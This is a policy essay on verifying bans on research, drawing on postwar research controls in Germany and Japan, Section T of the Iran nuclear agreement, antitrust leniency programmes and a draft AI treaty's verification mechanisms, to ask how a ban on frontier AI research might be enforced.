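Even work in the last row had to take place in an authorised establishment, which the commander could inspect. Every four months the establishment had to report all its activities, with enough data for a competent person to check the results. It had to list each problem under study, its possible uses, who paid for it and who was in charge. It also had to submit an annual report in language as non-technical as possible. All research and technical staff had to register.

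The head of an establishment and the head of each unit within it were responsible for compliance, so a prosecutor didn't have to prove who had initiated the forbidden work. Military Government courts could impose up to five years in prison, up to 15 years of hard labour or, in serious cases, death or hard labour for life. They could also dissolve the establishment and confiscate its property, an early version of the "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill.

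### The exception for theory

Article III treated fundamental research less strictly. It banned work that was "wholly or primarily" military, and banned other work only insofar as it required installations whose size or special construction would make them valuable for applied military research.

Suppose a physicist in 1947 wanted to study how neutrons spread through uranium. Building a reactor for this would have been illegal, even if the physicist cared only about the knowledge, because a weapons programme could have used the reactor. Designing a better fuel rod would have been applied nuclear physics, which Schedule A banned. The physicist could probably have worked out the equations on paper, but because nuclear physics was on Schedule A, the institute would have had to notify the commander and describe the work's "potentialities". The English text doesn't explicitly require the institute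 to wait for an answer. The French text of the same clause requires a *requête*, or request, so a French commander might have thought the institute had to wait.

The drafters therefore mostly controlled things that an inspector could find. But a calculation could still be illegal if the authorities judged it primarily military, and the law never defined "military nature". It is hard to know what this clause covered, because the law defined fundamental research by its search for knowledge. A study of converging shock waves, which is useful in bomb design, might have been an example. O'Reagan calls the law's definitions "nebulous".

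Copying Article III into an AI law would cause a problem the Allies mostly didn't have. A ban on all research that needs installations "valuable" for frontier AI would catch a lot of ordinary science, as would the engineering test in Sanders's data centre bill. The ban would also miss the small experiments in which many new methods begin.

### What officials did with the law

Each zone commander enforced the law separately. For the American zone, the CIA's *Research Establishments* (1951) lists ten kinds of form and report from 1946 to 1948, including a sheet of personal details for each researcher. Registrants in the American sector of Berlin included a botanist trying to get cellulose from papyrus, two mathematics institutes (one working on non-Euclidean geometry), and Clara Helene Ahnert, who made fingernail preparations. Justus Petri, a physicist with no listed colleagues, registered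 research in theoretical atomic physics and meteorology.

So the licence did reach people who may have had no equipment worth inspecting. But officials probably knew little about Petri's physics beyond what Petri wrote on the form, and we can't work out from a list of people who registered how many didn't. The breadth of the system also created extra work, since someone had to process the papers on nail varnish.

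Edelstein (1948), a former State Department adviser, complained in *Science as Reparations* that one American bureaucracy supervised university scientists and another supervised industrial ones. Edelstein added that the officials who approved projects had an understanding of science that was "not excessive".

In 1945, American planners worried that inspectors would lose interest after years of finding nothing subversive. They suggested giving research fellowships at German universities to people who would also act as observers. The French planned something similar with trainees, but eventually decided that students made poor intelligence agents. Amodei's proposal to embed outside evaluators in AI companies relies on the same kind of access, though the evaluators would be specialists.

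By 1948 the British had largely stopped worrying about theory. In a paper quoted by O'Reagan, their research board reasoned that atomic energy, guided missiles, and biological and chemical weapons would all take substantial engineering, which inspectors could easily spot. The board also feared some unknown discovery that would win the next war, but nobody could watch for something that nobody had imagined. It judged the law "largely designed to combat a danger which does not exist", but still wanted to keep it because the reports were useful to British intelligence.

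The board wasn't neutral, since its scientific staff wanted good relations with German colleagues. Its argument also assumes a long delay between a discovery and its use. *Pushed into Pragmatism* (Hall, 2019) reports that the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had stated that assumption explicitly in 1945, when he argued that pure research posed no particular threat because discoveries take so long to put into practice. A German who thought of a better bomb in 1948 would have needed factories that Germany didn't have, but an AI researcher who finds a better algorithm may be able to use it within weeks, on chips that are already running.

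Theoretical physics continued in the meantime. *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II* (Cassidy, 2019) describes how academic research revived in the British zone, which included Göttingen and had physicists such as Werner Heisenberg and Max von Laue. Heisenberg published on turbulence in these years, a subject close to the banned field of applied aerodynamics. Because this work was theoretical, it would have needed at most advance notice.

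The Allies relaxed the controls for reasons that had little to do with whether they worked. Hall writes that Law No. 25 threatened Germany's ability to support itself, when the British zone was already costing Britain about £140 million over two years. The Soviet Union was also replacing Germany as the enemy, and British officials came to see German science as an asset. Some supervision continued. Bavaria's official gazette, the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt (1949), carries a new Military Government law on supervising research, dated 12 September 1949. According to Ritter, in *Big Science in Germany Past and Present*, the bans on applied nuclear physics, applied aerodynamics and rocket propulsion ended in 1955, when West Germany regained sovereignty.

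No German weapons programme emerged in those years. This is weak evidence that the research controls worked, because a country with ruined industry and under military occupation was unlikely to produce one anyway.

### Japan's secret orders and total ban

In Japan the rules were stricter and, for a time, partly secret. Tanaka (2013), in *Burgeoning of Special U.S.-Japan Relations with Nuclear Energy*, reconstructs the sequence from American records. In September 1945 the occupation authorities published a directive that banned the large-scale separation of uranium-235 and required laboratories to accept inspection. It did not ban other nuclear physics. The physicist Yoshio Nishina asked to use a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and received permission on 17 October.

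Two weeks later the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent an unpublished order that forbade all research on "atomic energy and related matters" and told the occupation forces to seize the equipment. In November the Americans destroyed the cyclotrons at three Japanese institutions and dumped them in the sea. Scientists in the United States were furious, and the Secretary of War, Robert Patterson, had to apologise and admit that the order was a mistake.

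The research ban remained in force after the apology. A new order in December freed the scientists whom the earlier one had told the army to detain, but it still forbade atomic research. The Joint Chiefs did not allow the occupation authorities to publish the new order, so Japanese scientists could read only the less strict September directive. Officials had to rely largely on the scientists' self-restraint to keep them within the stricter rule. By March 1946 a senior occupation official was warning that the published directive could not be interpreted broadly enough to cover the secret orders.

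An AI agency that worried about advertising the algorithms it banned would be tempted to keep the list secret. It would then have the same trouble, because researchers can't avoid a method if nobody tells them it is forbidden.

American officials then tried to match the rules for Japan to those for Germany. The State–War–Navy Coordinating Committee's *Appendix “B” of SWNCC 52/23 as Approved December 6* (1946) repeats Article III almost word for word, adding "in the field of atomic energy". It would also have let laboratories produce tiny quantities of fissionable material for basic research and teaching.

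The proposal went to the Far Eastern Commission, the 11-country body that set occupation policy. Australia, New Zealand, France and India had already objected to an earlier version. In Tanaka's reading, Soviet delegates suspected the Americans wanted to draw Japan into American atomic research. Chinese delegates brought up Japan's wartime experiments on humans. On 30 January 1947 the commission unanimously banned all atomic energy research, fundamental or applied. The United States could have vetoed the decision, but it mainly wanted other countries to share responsibility for whatever rule resulted.

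The commission's ban had no exception for work without special installations, so it formally covered even theoretical work done with pencil and paper. It lasted until the peace treaty took effect on 28 April 1952. But it applied only to atomic energy, and neighbouring fields of theory did well. In Tokyo, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who needed little more than paper, did much of the work on quantum electrodynamics (the theory of how light and matter interact) that earned him a share of the 1965 Nobel Prize in Physics.

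### What the occupiers had that a democracy lacks

The Allies had powers that no elected government has in peacetime. In each zone, the same military government inspected the laboratories, decided which could open and tried anyone who broke the rules, and no German constitution limited it. Scientists also depended on the occupiers for material support, and Hall lists books, equipment, housing, food and heating among the things that helped win them over once the British decided to support research.

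Germany's most important research was also concentrated in a few places. The Kaiser Wilhelm Society, the leading network outside the universities, had about forty institutes. AI regulators may have the same advantage, because only a few companies train frontier models. A democracy could license those companies, make a named executive liable for each laboratory and require a register of research staff. Governments already regulate hospitals and nuclear plants in similar ways, so this part of Law No. 25 doesn't depend on an occupation.

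This kind of licence is weakest against people outside the licensed institutions. In July 1946 a British research board noted that Law No. 25 did not cover scientists who were out of work or outside a research establishment. Read strictly, the law allowed them no research, but they had no laboratory to inspect and no director to hold responsible. Without a laboratory, a nuclear physicist could do little except calculate, but an AI researcher with eight chips at home can run experiments.

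The British board worried more about where such people might go than about what they might discover at home. It expected them to find "a ready market" with the Russians and, to a lesser degree, the French. All four powers had signed the same law, but they were competing for the same scientists, so strictness in one zone helped recruiters from another. A country that banned AI research by itself would immediately face the problem of losing researchers to other countries, as would the parties to a treaty once one of them began to cheat.

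The British recruited some scientists mainly to keep them from the Soviet Union. Under Operation Matchbox, they put others up in a "transit hotel" with extra rations and a small stipend, in return for reports on their research. Some of these scientists became so frustrated that they grew more willing to work for the Soviets. The board also seriously considered imprisoning the most valuable experts permanently, but rejected the idea as impractical. Money, permission to do research, and growing fear of the Soviet Union eventually kept most of the scientists in the West.

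## Banning a kind of computation: the Iran nuclear agreement

In July 2015, Iran accepted a ban on one kind of software work as part of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), an agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union. Unlike the occupiers of Germany and Japan, who could search any laboratory they liked, these parties had to bargain with a sovereign state that denied ever wanting a bomb. Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for relief from sanctions.

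Most of the agreement's limits concern things an inspector can count or weigh, such as centrifuges and uranium, but Section T of the first annex concerns weapon design. In it, Iran promises not to engage in four activities "which could contribute to the development of a nuclear explosive device", including "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The agreement's full text is attached to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), which endorsed it.

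| Activity | Could Iran get permission? |
|---|---|
| Computer models that simulate nuclear explosive devices | No |
| Multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for such a device | Yes, for non-nuclear purposes and under monitoring |
| Certain high-speed cameras and X-ray cameras suitable for developing one | Yes, on the same terms |
| Explosively driven neutron sources and special materials for them | No |

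The four verbs cover even the early stages of the work. An engineer who plans such a program but never runs it is already designing a model, and one who copies a foreign program is acquiring one. The clause sets no threshold for computing power or accuracy, and the negotiators defined none of its terms.

Permission would have come from the Joint Commission, a body of the eight parties. The negotiators presumably allowed exceptions for detonation systems because industry also uses them, for example in oil exploration. Simulating a bomb has no comparable civilian use, so a flat ban deprived Iran of little that it could openly defend.

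Many limits in the annex last between 10 and 25 years, but Section T has no end date. The Council's resolution was set to end in October 2025, so the ban could in principle outlast the Council's request that the IAEA verify it. The Council also declared that the deal set no precedent for any other state, so someone drafting an AI treaty can copy the idea but can't cite it as a rule other countries have accepted.

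### Work without a signature

Weapon designers use simulation to predict how a device would behave before they build it. David Albright, a physicist who heads the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, told Lipin (2024), in *Researchers*, that modelling reduces the number of experiments a country needs and gives it more confidence that a device would work. Modelling doesn't supply the nuclear material, which is usually the harder part of making a weapon.

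The work requires a program, some input data and a person who can interpret the results. It involves no uranium, gives off no radiation and needs no special building. Much of the software is general-purpose. Albright and two colleagues acknowledge that many Western universities use the program that appears most often in the Iranian papers they studied, although it came from an American weapons laboratory. An inspector in the same room would see an engineer looking at numbers on a screen. Even if the inspector could monitor what the computer runs, as the United States tried to do with some exported supercomputers, they would still have to work out what the numbers represent.

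An IAEA investigation that ended in December 2015 shows how much physical evidence helps inspectors check a country's account, even 15 years later. The agency wanted to know what Iran had done at Parchin, a military complex, and Iran said the building in question had always stored chemicals for making explosives. Physical evidence contradicted this account, even though Iran had refurbished the building and scraped the ground around it. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) reports that samples from the site contained none of the compounds that such storage would have left, and that satellite images indicated a large cylinder there in 2000.

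Computer modelling left the agency nothing to sample, so it relied on intelligence from member states and on papers that Iranians had published. Iran said some of the papers came from one person's doctoral research, and it showed inspectors the thesis. It denied ever modelling a nuclear device. It said other modelling was conventional military work and refused to discuss it for that reason.

However, inspectors noticed that the published papers shared passages of text and some dimensions and other parameters with the secret studies that member states had described. The IAEA concluded that Iran had modelled a nuclear explosive device before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though it called the calculations "incomplete and fragmented". When the New York Times described this as "actively designing a nuclear weapon until 2009", the Arms Control Association objected in *The P5+1 and Iran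 Nuclear Deal Alert, December 4*, arguing that such modelling is necessary for a weapon but doesn't amount to a design.

So an inspectorate can establish that somebody ran forbidden simulations if foreign spies give it information it can compare with the public record. In this case, doing so took at least six years, and people immediately began to argue about how to interpret the simulations.

### Whether anyone could verify it

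Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, testified to Congress eight days after the deal. He named computer models among the items that would be "extremely difficult to verify", because they involve nothing nuclear and leave no obvious sign for an inspector to look for (Heinonen, 2015, *Testimony on ‘The Iran Nuclear Deal and Its Impact on Terrorism Financing’*).

Heinonen also criticised the procedure for getting into suspect sites. Under the deal, the IAEA must first tell Iran its concerns and ask for an explanation. If the answer doesn't satisfy the agency, it can request access in writing, with reasons. Iran and the agency then have 14 days to agree on a solution. If they fail, the Joint Commission has 7 days to decide what Iran must do, by a vote of at least five of its eight members, and Iran has 3 days to do it. These steps can take up to 24 days from the request for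 access, and the earlier exchange has no deadline.

Heinonen accepted that Iran couldn't erase a large facility in three weeks without leaving traces, but thought it might clean up a small one. The problem is much worse for software, because someone can wipe or move a disk in an afternoon. The procedure also gives inspectors access to "locations", but a program doesn't have to stay in one location.

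Heinonen also worried that the agency would have to show its evidence. A government may refuse to reveal how it learned of a secret project, and Russia may not accept evidence that convinces the United States. The voting rule was meant to prevent a deadlock, since the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU together had five votes, but that number fell to four when the United States left the deal in 2018.

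The dispute became public in September 2017, when Yukiya Amano, then head of the IAEA, told Reuters that "our tools are limited" on Section T. Amano explained that Iran had promised elsewhere in the deal to declare its activities or to let inspectors in, but Section T contained no such promise. The section doesn't mention the IAEA. Murphy (2017) reported in *IAEA Chief Calls for Clarity on Disputed Section of Iran Nuclear Deal* that Russia had concluded the agency had no authority to verify the section. Amano asked the Joint Commission to clarify which technology the section covered and what inspectors could do about it.

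In *Verifying Section T of the Iran Nuclear Deal*, Albright (2017) had already complained that the IAEA's quarterly reports didn't mention the section until June 2017, and then only in one general sentence. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the agency was doing more than reading Iranian journals. Albright wanted Iran to declare the relevant equipment and sites so inspectors could check that nobody was misusing them.

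Jarrett Blanc, who had worked on implementing the deal at the State Department, replied the following month in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (Blanc 2017). He pointed out that the Security Council had asked the IAEA to verify all of Iran's nuclear commitments under the deal, which include Section T. The agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95 percent of this verification under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access at short notice. The cases it couldn't handle had not come up.

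The 90 percent figure covers all of Section T, most of which concerns equipment. The agency could have been right about 90 percent of the task and still have had little chance of finding a program. The figure also depended on Iran continuing to apply the Additional Protocol, which it stopped doing in February 2021.

Blanc's objection to equipment lists is more persuasive. The IAEA's technical managers wanted the parties to agree on exact specifications for suspicious equipment. Blanc feared that this would in effect permit Iran to work just below each limit, and would make it harder for inspectors to pursue something that looked wrong in context. Blanc also expected any declaration by Iran to be incomplete and misleading, and thought foreign intelligence was a better starting point.

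Brookings' *Preventing Iranian nuclear weapons work*, by a former American negotiator, makes another argument for broad wording. Diplomats who confront a government about suspicious research usually end up arguing about intent. If the research is banned outright, any sign of it is a serious breach, whatever the government says it was for. This works well for a neutron source but less well for a computer model, because the ban covers only models that simulate nuclear explosive devices. Iran can't excuse simulating a bomb by saying it was only curious, but it can say that the program simulates something else.

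### The modelling of 2024

In early 2024, American and Israeli intelligence services learned that Iranian scientists were doing computer modelling that could help develop a nuclear weapon. According to Axios' *U.S. and Israel assessing new intelligence about Iran nuclear models* (2024), nobody was sure what the modelling was for. Some officials in both countries considered it a worrying signal, and others called it a "blip".

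The Biden administration questioned Iran in a private warning, and Iran replied with explanations and an assurance that its policy hadn't changed. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that the reply, along with other information, had eased some of the concern. Yaakov Nagel, a former Israeli national security adviser, was not reassured. He said that several dozen scientists were working "under an academic umbrella" on experiments that also had civilian uses.

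American intelligence then changed its wording. For years, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had told Congress that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable nuclear device. In July, ODNI (2024) left that sentence out and wrote that some of Iran's activities since 2020 "better position it to produce a nuclear device", if it decides to build one. ODNI didn't say publicly what the activities were, but Albright thought they probably included modelling.

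The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2024), a think tank that opposed the nuclear deal, took the omission to mean that the agencies no longer believed Iran had paused weapons work. That is a large inference from one missing sentence. In November, ODNI (2024) stated that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon as of 26 September. The annual threat assessment of March 2025, quoted in The Intercept (2025), added that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then supreme leader, had not reauthorised the weapons programme suspended in 2003. Both statements can be true while scientists run simulations, because the statements concern a decision to build a bomb. The modelling may have been meant to shorten the work if that decision ever came.

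Ariel Levite, a former Israeli nuclear official now at the Carnegie Endowment, gave Lipin three possible explanations. Iran might be warning its enemies, its leader might have relaxed the religious ruling against nuclear weapons, or enthusiasts might be testing how far they could go. "We are left in a guessing game," Levite said, but his own guess was a mixture of all three.

### What 157 papers can prove

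The most detailed public accusation relies on published papers. Gorwitz, Giveh and Albright (2024), in *Iran’s Likely Violations of Section T*, surveyed several hundred recent Iranian scientific publications and closely examined 157 of them. They selected papers that discussed technology relevant to weapons, with an emphasis on modelling. They concluded that Iran was "disregarding, likely violating" the ban on computer models by spreading the work across universities under academic cover.

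Iran has at least planned something like this before. A document that the Times of London revealed in 2009 described moving equipment to universities to disguise its purpose, and hiring graduate students who might not fully know what they were working on. A large archive that Israel stole in 2018 showed that Iranian scientists had modelled nuclear detonations before 2003. Gorwitz and colleagues also quote a Defence Ministry spokesman saying that SPND, the military research organisation that grew out of the old weapons programme, has contracts with 100 universities.

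But the papers don't describe bombs. Albright told Lipin that it is "not obvious from reading the documents" that the researchers are working on codes for nuclear weapons. The survey includes research on joining metal sheets, shielding for the production of a medical isotope, and Tehran's research reactor. Iran has a power reactor and a large conventional arms industry, so its engineers would publish on many of these subjects even if nobody in the country wanted a bomb.

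Bayes' rule makes the difficulty more precise. The odds that Iran has a covert modelling programme, after someone reads the papers, equal the odds beforehand multiplied by

P(papers | covert programme) / P(papers | no covert programme)

Suppose an analyst starts with a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, that a country has a covert programme. Suppose a country with such a programme would produce a literature like this 90% of the time, and a country with only reactors and conventional weapons 75% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the literature raises the probability from 25% to about 29%. If the analyst instead finds that a paper shares text and parameters with a secret weapons study, the ratio might be 20, which would raise the probability from 25% to about 87%. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why the IAEA's textual matches in 2015 were much stronger evidence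 than a large number of relevant papers.

Counting more papers wouldn't settle it either, because the team picked papers for their relevance. A better test would be to apply the same selection to a country with similar industries and no suspected weapons programme, such as South Korea or Brazil, and count the results. Without that comparison, the figure of 157 is hard to interpret. The theory should also be falsifiable. Gorwitz and colleagues suggest that the open papers may be only a small part of the work, since weapons designers would keep their best work secret. That may well be true, but then finding few papers would be weak evidence against the theory, and finding many is equally weak evidence for it.

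The accusation also depends on a broad reading of the text. Section T bans models that simulate nuclear explosive devices, but not training people who could later write such models. Much of what the study describes is this kind of training. It argues that university work keeps a pool of experts on "hot standby". That could be a danger, perhaps a larger one than any single program, but the negotiators didn't forbid it.

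The survey does show which universities have the skills and software, and which authors have past links to the weapons programme. An intelligence service could use it to decide whom to watch.

### After the sanctions returned

By 2024, Section T had almost no practical force. Iran had been saying since 2020 that the deal's limits no longer bound it. Gorwitz and colleagues write that nobody ever seriously implemented the section and that some of its designers had thought it unverifiable, but they still used it as a standard for judging Iran's behaviour.

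In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. According to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*, the two governments had shared intelligence beforehand about possible weapons work, including advanced computer modelling, but the Americans wanted more conclusive signs while the Israelis preferred to act on early warning. Israel killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists, who were among its first targets. In the same week, Amano's successor at the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*.

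That August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's mechanism for restoring UN sanctions, which returned at the end of September. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat this as grounds to stop meeting its commitments. Iran, Russia and China called the move invalid and said Resolution 2231 expired in October. On the European view, the Council's request that the IAEA verify the deal may still formally stand, because the clause restoring the sanctions doesn't cancel it. But the IAEA has little left to verify if Iran no longer accepts the commitments.

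The restored resolutions are better suited to software in one way, because the 2010 resolution called on Iran to give the IAEA access to "all sites, equipment, persons and documents" it requested. Someone looking for a program would learn more from its author or the author's notes than from visiting the building. But those resolutions don't repeat the ban on computer models, and Iran doesn't accept that they are in force. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still forbids Iran to manufacture a nuclear weapon, but it doesn't specify whether simulating one counts, a loophole Albright had praised Section T for closing.

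The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026. The interim agreement that June called on Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Arab News' *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program* (2026) reported that the parties had left the rest of the nuclear programme to two months of further talks, so any successor to Section T was left to those talks too.

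### What an AI law could copy

The Iran agreement's four verbs, "designing, developing, acquiring, or using", would transfer easily to a law on AI research. They cover more of the research process than "develop" does in the Sanders–Casar bill, and they would apply to an engineer who works out a training method but never runs it.

It is harder to find an equivalent in AI research for the bomb simulations that the agreement bans. A specialist can often recognize a bomb simulation from the shapes and materials in it, and the IAEA judged that some of the Iranian modelling had no use except for a nuclear device. The passage-skipping trick would look the same in a chatbot and in a translation system, so even with the complete code, an inspector might not know whether the work was restricted. A ban with no exemptions would also prevent far more useful work, since AI methods, unlike bomb simulations,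 have ordinary uses.

On the other hand, Iran's scientists denied that they were working on a bomb, while several AI companies openly say they are trying to build superintelligence. The companies' purpose would be easy to prove, at least until a ban gave them a reason to stop stating it. They also need to test their best ideas at scale, while a bomb simulation may not need such testing.

Section T was most useful as a reason to ask questions. Under a treaty, one government could ask another why its researchers had started to work on a restricted subject, and compare the answer with what its own spies knew. Blanc's preference for loose wording makes sense here, because vague terms leave investigators free to follow up anything odd. Criminal law has to be more precise, because a researcher who faces 20 years in prison is entitled to know exactly what is banned, even if that shows everyone how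 to stay just within the law. An AI treaty might therefore need loose wording between governments and much tighter wording in the national laws that carry it out. Foreign governments could then complain about some research that could not be prosecuted.

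## Finding forbidden research through people and records

Foreign intelligence agencies supplied much of what inspectors learned about Iran's computer models. Within a country, police and regulators have other ways to catch people whose offence consists of talk and documents. They have decades of practice investigating price-fixing, in which rival companies secretly agree on what to charge. In American law the agreement itself is the crime, so two sales managers can commit it over lunch, and their memories may be the only evidence.

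### How price-fixers get caught

The US Justice Department breaks up many cartels through a leniency programme that gives the first company to confess complete immunity from criminal prosecution. Its employees also get immunity if they cooperate. The second company can get a smaller fine at best. Richard Powers, then a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, said in the speech *A Matter of Trust* (2020) that some companies had come second by only hours. A company can reserve first place as soon as its lawyers find signs of a possible offence. It must then investigate itself, hand over documents wherever they are, and cooperate until the last prosecution is over.

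Coming forward first is worth a great deal. When the department investigated sellers of packaged seafood, StarKist pleaded guilty and was fined $100 million, the statutory maximum. Bumble Bee paid $25 million because it couldn't afford more, and a jury convicted its former chief executive. Powers pointed out that with leniency, either company would have paid no criminal fine and none of its employees would have been prosecuted.

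The offer works because cartel members have to worry about each other. Suppose a company thinks there is a probability p that the authorities will uncover the cartel on their own, and a probability q that another member will confess first. If the company stays silent, its chance of conviction is q + (1 − q)p. If p is 10% and no partner will confess, that chance is 10%. If there is an even chance that a partner will confess, it rises to 55%. The partners can make the same calculation, which makes each of them more likely to confess. Someone who breaks the law alone has no partner who could confess, so q is zero and there is no race to confess first.

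The Justice Department received one leniency application in 1992, the year before it adopted the modern version of the programme. For the Defense, a magazine for defence lawyers, reports that the department was getting about one a month by 2003 and that more than 60 countries now have similar policies. But most applicants seem to come forward only after an investigation has begun, so leniency often helps prove a case that officials had already found some other way.

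The programme's success is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead studied the timing of American cases over 20 years. If leniency improves detection, discoveries should jump when it begins, and if it also deters people from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall below their old level. The data fit both predictions.

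Fear of punishment seems to matter more than other incentives to confess. In 2004 Congress reduced the civil damages successful applicants have to pay. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 78 applications in the six years before the change and 81 in the six years after it. But nearly twice as many successful applicants after the change reported cartels the department hadn't known about. Most of the defence lawyers GAO asked said that prison and corporate fines were the main reasons to confess, both before and after the law.

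Long prison sentences would make people afraid of being caught breaking a research ban, but a company would often break it alone, with no rival holding evidence against it. Immunity for companies would help mainly when two of them share a method, or when members of an underground network trade results. Inside a single company, the race to report would have to be between employees. Antitrust law offers a model for this too, since the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leniency Policy* also covers individuals who report their own part in a cartel.

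Price-fixing also has victims who may complain, because buyers can notice when several suppliers raise prices in the same week. A better training method doesn't overcharge anyone, so it has no such victims to report it. A confession usually ends a cartel, but people who know a forbidden algorithm would still know it after one of them confessed. Prosecutors would have to give immunity to someone who could still do what the law forbids.

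### Three kinds of violator

Scher, who drafted the treaty with colleagues, asks how governments could check that people obey its research ban, but leaves open which research the ban should cover. Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with excellent security and perhaps hidden data centres. A known company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek has the expertise to break the ban but generally obeys the law. Isolated academics and other researchers with few resources may break it out of conviction.

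The paper lists 28 possible mechanisms: 8 for finding or preventing secret projects, 12 for watching organisations that have declared themselves to the authorities, 5 for monitoring chips, and 3 for keeping capable models and methods from spreading. Some are not verification in the ordinary sense, such as having world leaders announce that taking part in a secret project is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. Scher ranks the mechanisms only informally and accepts that some may turn out to be undesirable.

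### Getting people to talk

Scher expects whistleblowing and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding secret projects. The model for rewards is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. It pays 10 to 30 percent of the sanctions collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A whistleblower would receive $10 million to $30 million from a fine the size of StarKist's.

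Rewards for reporting work best against a known company, because so many people there know about its projects. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people reports it is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5% for five people and 99% for 470, the number of contributors OpenAI listed for its model GPT-5. In reality, colleagues' decisions are not independent, since they have common loyalties and often own stock that an accusation would make less valuable. The true chance could be much lower, but a secret would still be harder to keep in a larger group.

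A secret state project can choose loyal staff, tell each of them very little and threaten their families, so Scher suggests offering asylum to relatives as well. Article X of Scher and colleagues' treaty protects whistleblowers, their family members and close associates against harms including dismissal, blacklisting, visa cancellation and violence. A government that has decided to cheat will probably ignore these protections, so they would mostly help people who have already left the country.

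The American formula would also pay whistleblowers nothing in some important cases. Nobody could collect a fine from a foreign government's secret laboratory, and a hobbyist with eight chips could pay only a small one. The securities programme pays only when sanctions exceed $1 million. An AI law could instead offer a fixed sum from public funds, but the only people able to report an isolated researcher might be a spouse or a chip dealer.

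Inspectors can interview people who would never volunteer information, questioning colleagues separately and comparing their accounts to make a shared lie harder to maintain. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at the sites they visit. Interviews would work well at a known company, and could also expose a secret state project if well-known researchers can't explain what they did over the past year. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but a researcher from a secret project would then have to confess in front of the government that runs it.

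Lie detectors wouldn't solve this. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors test 5,000 researchers, ten of whom are guilty, with a method that catches 80% of liars and wrongly flags 10% of honest people. The method would flag 8 guilty people and 499 innocent ones. Scher thinks even a weak signal could be a reason to investigate further, but in this example nearly everyone investigated would be innocent.

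Search warrants are probably the best tool against an isolated researcher, if the police already have a suspect. Research is hard to do without writing things down, so a search of someone's computers would often turn up notes and test results. Warrants also work against companies. Searching a secret state project would require an international warrant, perhaps approved by a judge whom the host country had agreed to. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse. No member has ever done so, which suggests that governments fear the political consequences of such a demand even when they have a legal right to make it.

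Officials who don't yet have a suspect could run a sting. They could pose as recruiters for a secret project and see who applies, or as buyers of computing time and see who sells. This might catch people who want to join a network, but it would miss someone content to work alone, and a state project doesn't need to advertise.

### Making organisations keep watch on themselves

The other mechanisms apply to organisations the authorities already know about. They would not help find a secret state laboratory or a person working at home, though they would make it harder for either to get help from people with respectable jobs.

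The most intrusive method is to put full-time auditors inside the company. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, and each plant has two. But a nuclear inspector watches a machine whose normal behaviour is well understood, while an auditor at an AI company would have to follow many experiments whose purpose may be clear only to the people running them. The auditor would need roughly the same skills as the staff, and someone with those skills might prefer a job at the company, at least while it could still offer interesting work. Auditors can also become too friendly with the people they see every day, or pass what they learn to a competitor.

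Signed attestations are much cheaper. Scher suggests that five or more employees from different divisions should regularly declare that no restricted research is under way or planned. The precedent is the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, under which chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for false statements. A highly competent cheat would lie or choose signatories who knew nothing. But a manager who would otherwise have ignored signs of restricted research would have to ask questions or risk signing a false statement.

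Attestations could also make leniency more effective inside a single company. If five people have signed the same false statement, each has to worry that another will confess first. A legislature that combined attestations with leniency could create suspicion like that between cartel members, even among people who had never agreed to break the law together.

Records let inspectors check what people tell them. A company might have to preserve meeting notes, changes to its code and logs of what its chips were doing, and hand over a selection on request. To make any later changes detectable, the company could calculate a short digital fingerprint of each day's files and give only the fingerprint to the authorities, which would keep its trade secrets private until an inspector asked for the files. If someone had altered a single character by then, the fingerprint would no longer match. But a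 matching fingerprint shows only that the company hasn't changed what it wrote down. A team could keep the forbidden part of its research out of the records by discussing it on a walk.

Finally, registration would require researchers at high-risk organisations to describe their planned work before starting. American universities already review experiments on people this way, and drug companies need clearance for clinical trials. Scher sees registration mainly as a way to prevent accidents. It also removes excuses, because either officials approved the plan by mistake or the researcher bypassed the system by not submitting it. The Allies' paperwork in Germany had a similar purpose. Registration is less useful when results are hard to predict, as they usually are in AI, and researchers might describe a project so broadly that almost anything they later do would fit.

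### Who would be on the list

Article IX of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers research verification. Each country would set up or designate an agency to stay in contact with people working near the restricted subjects, punish violations, and provide a secure channel for researchers who find a restricted result by accident. The United States and China would conduct interviews, provide auditors for selected organisations, and monitor where people with relevant experience are employed. An older version, *Article IX* on the website of If Anyone Builds It, gave the interviews and auditors to an international agency. It also called for monitoring researchers' "whereabouts", which the later draft drops.

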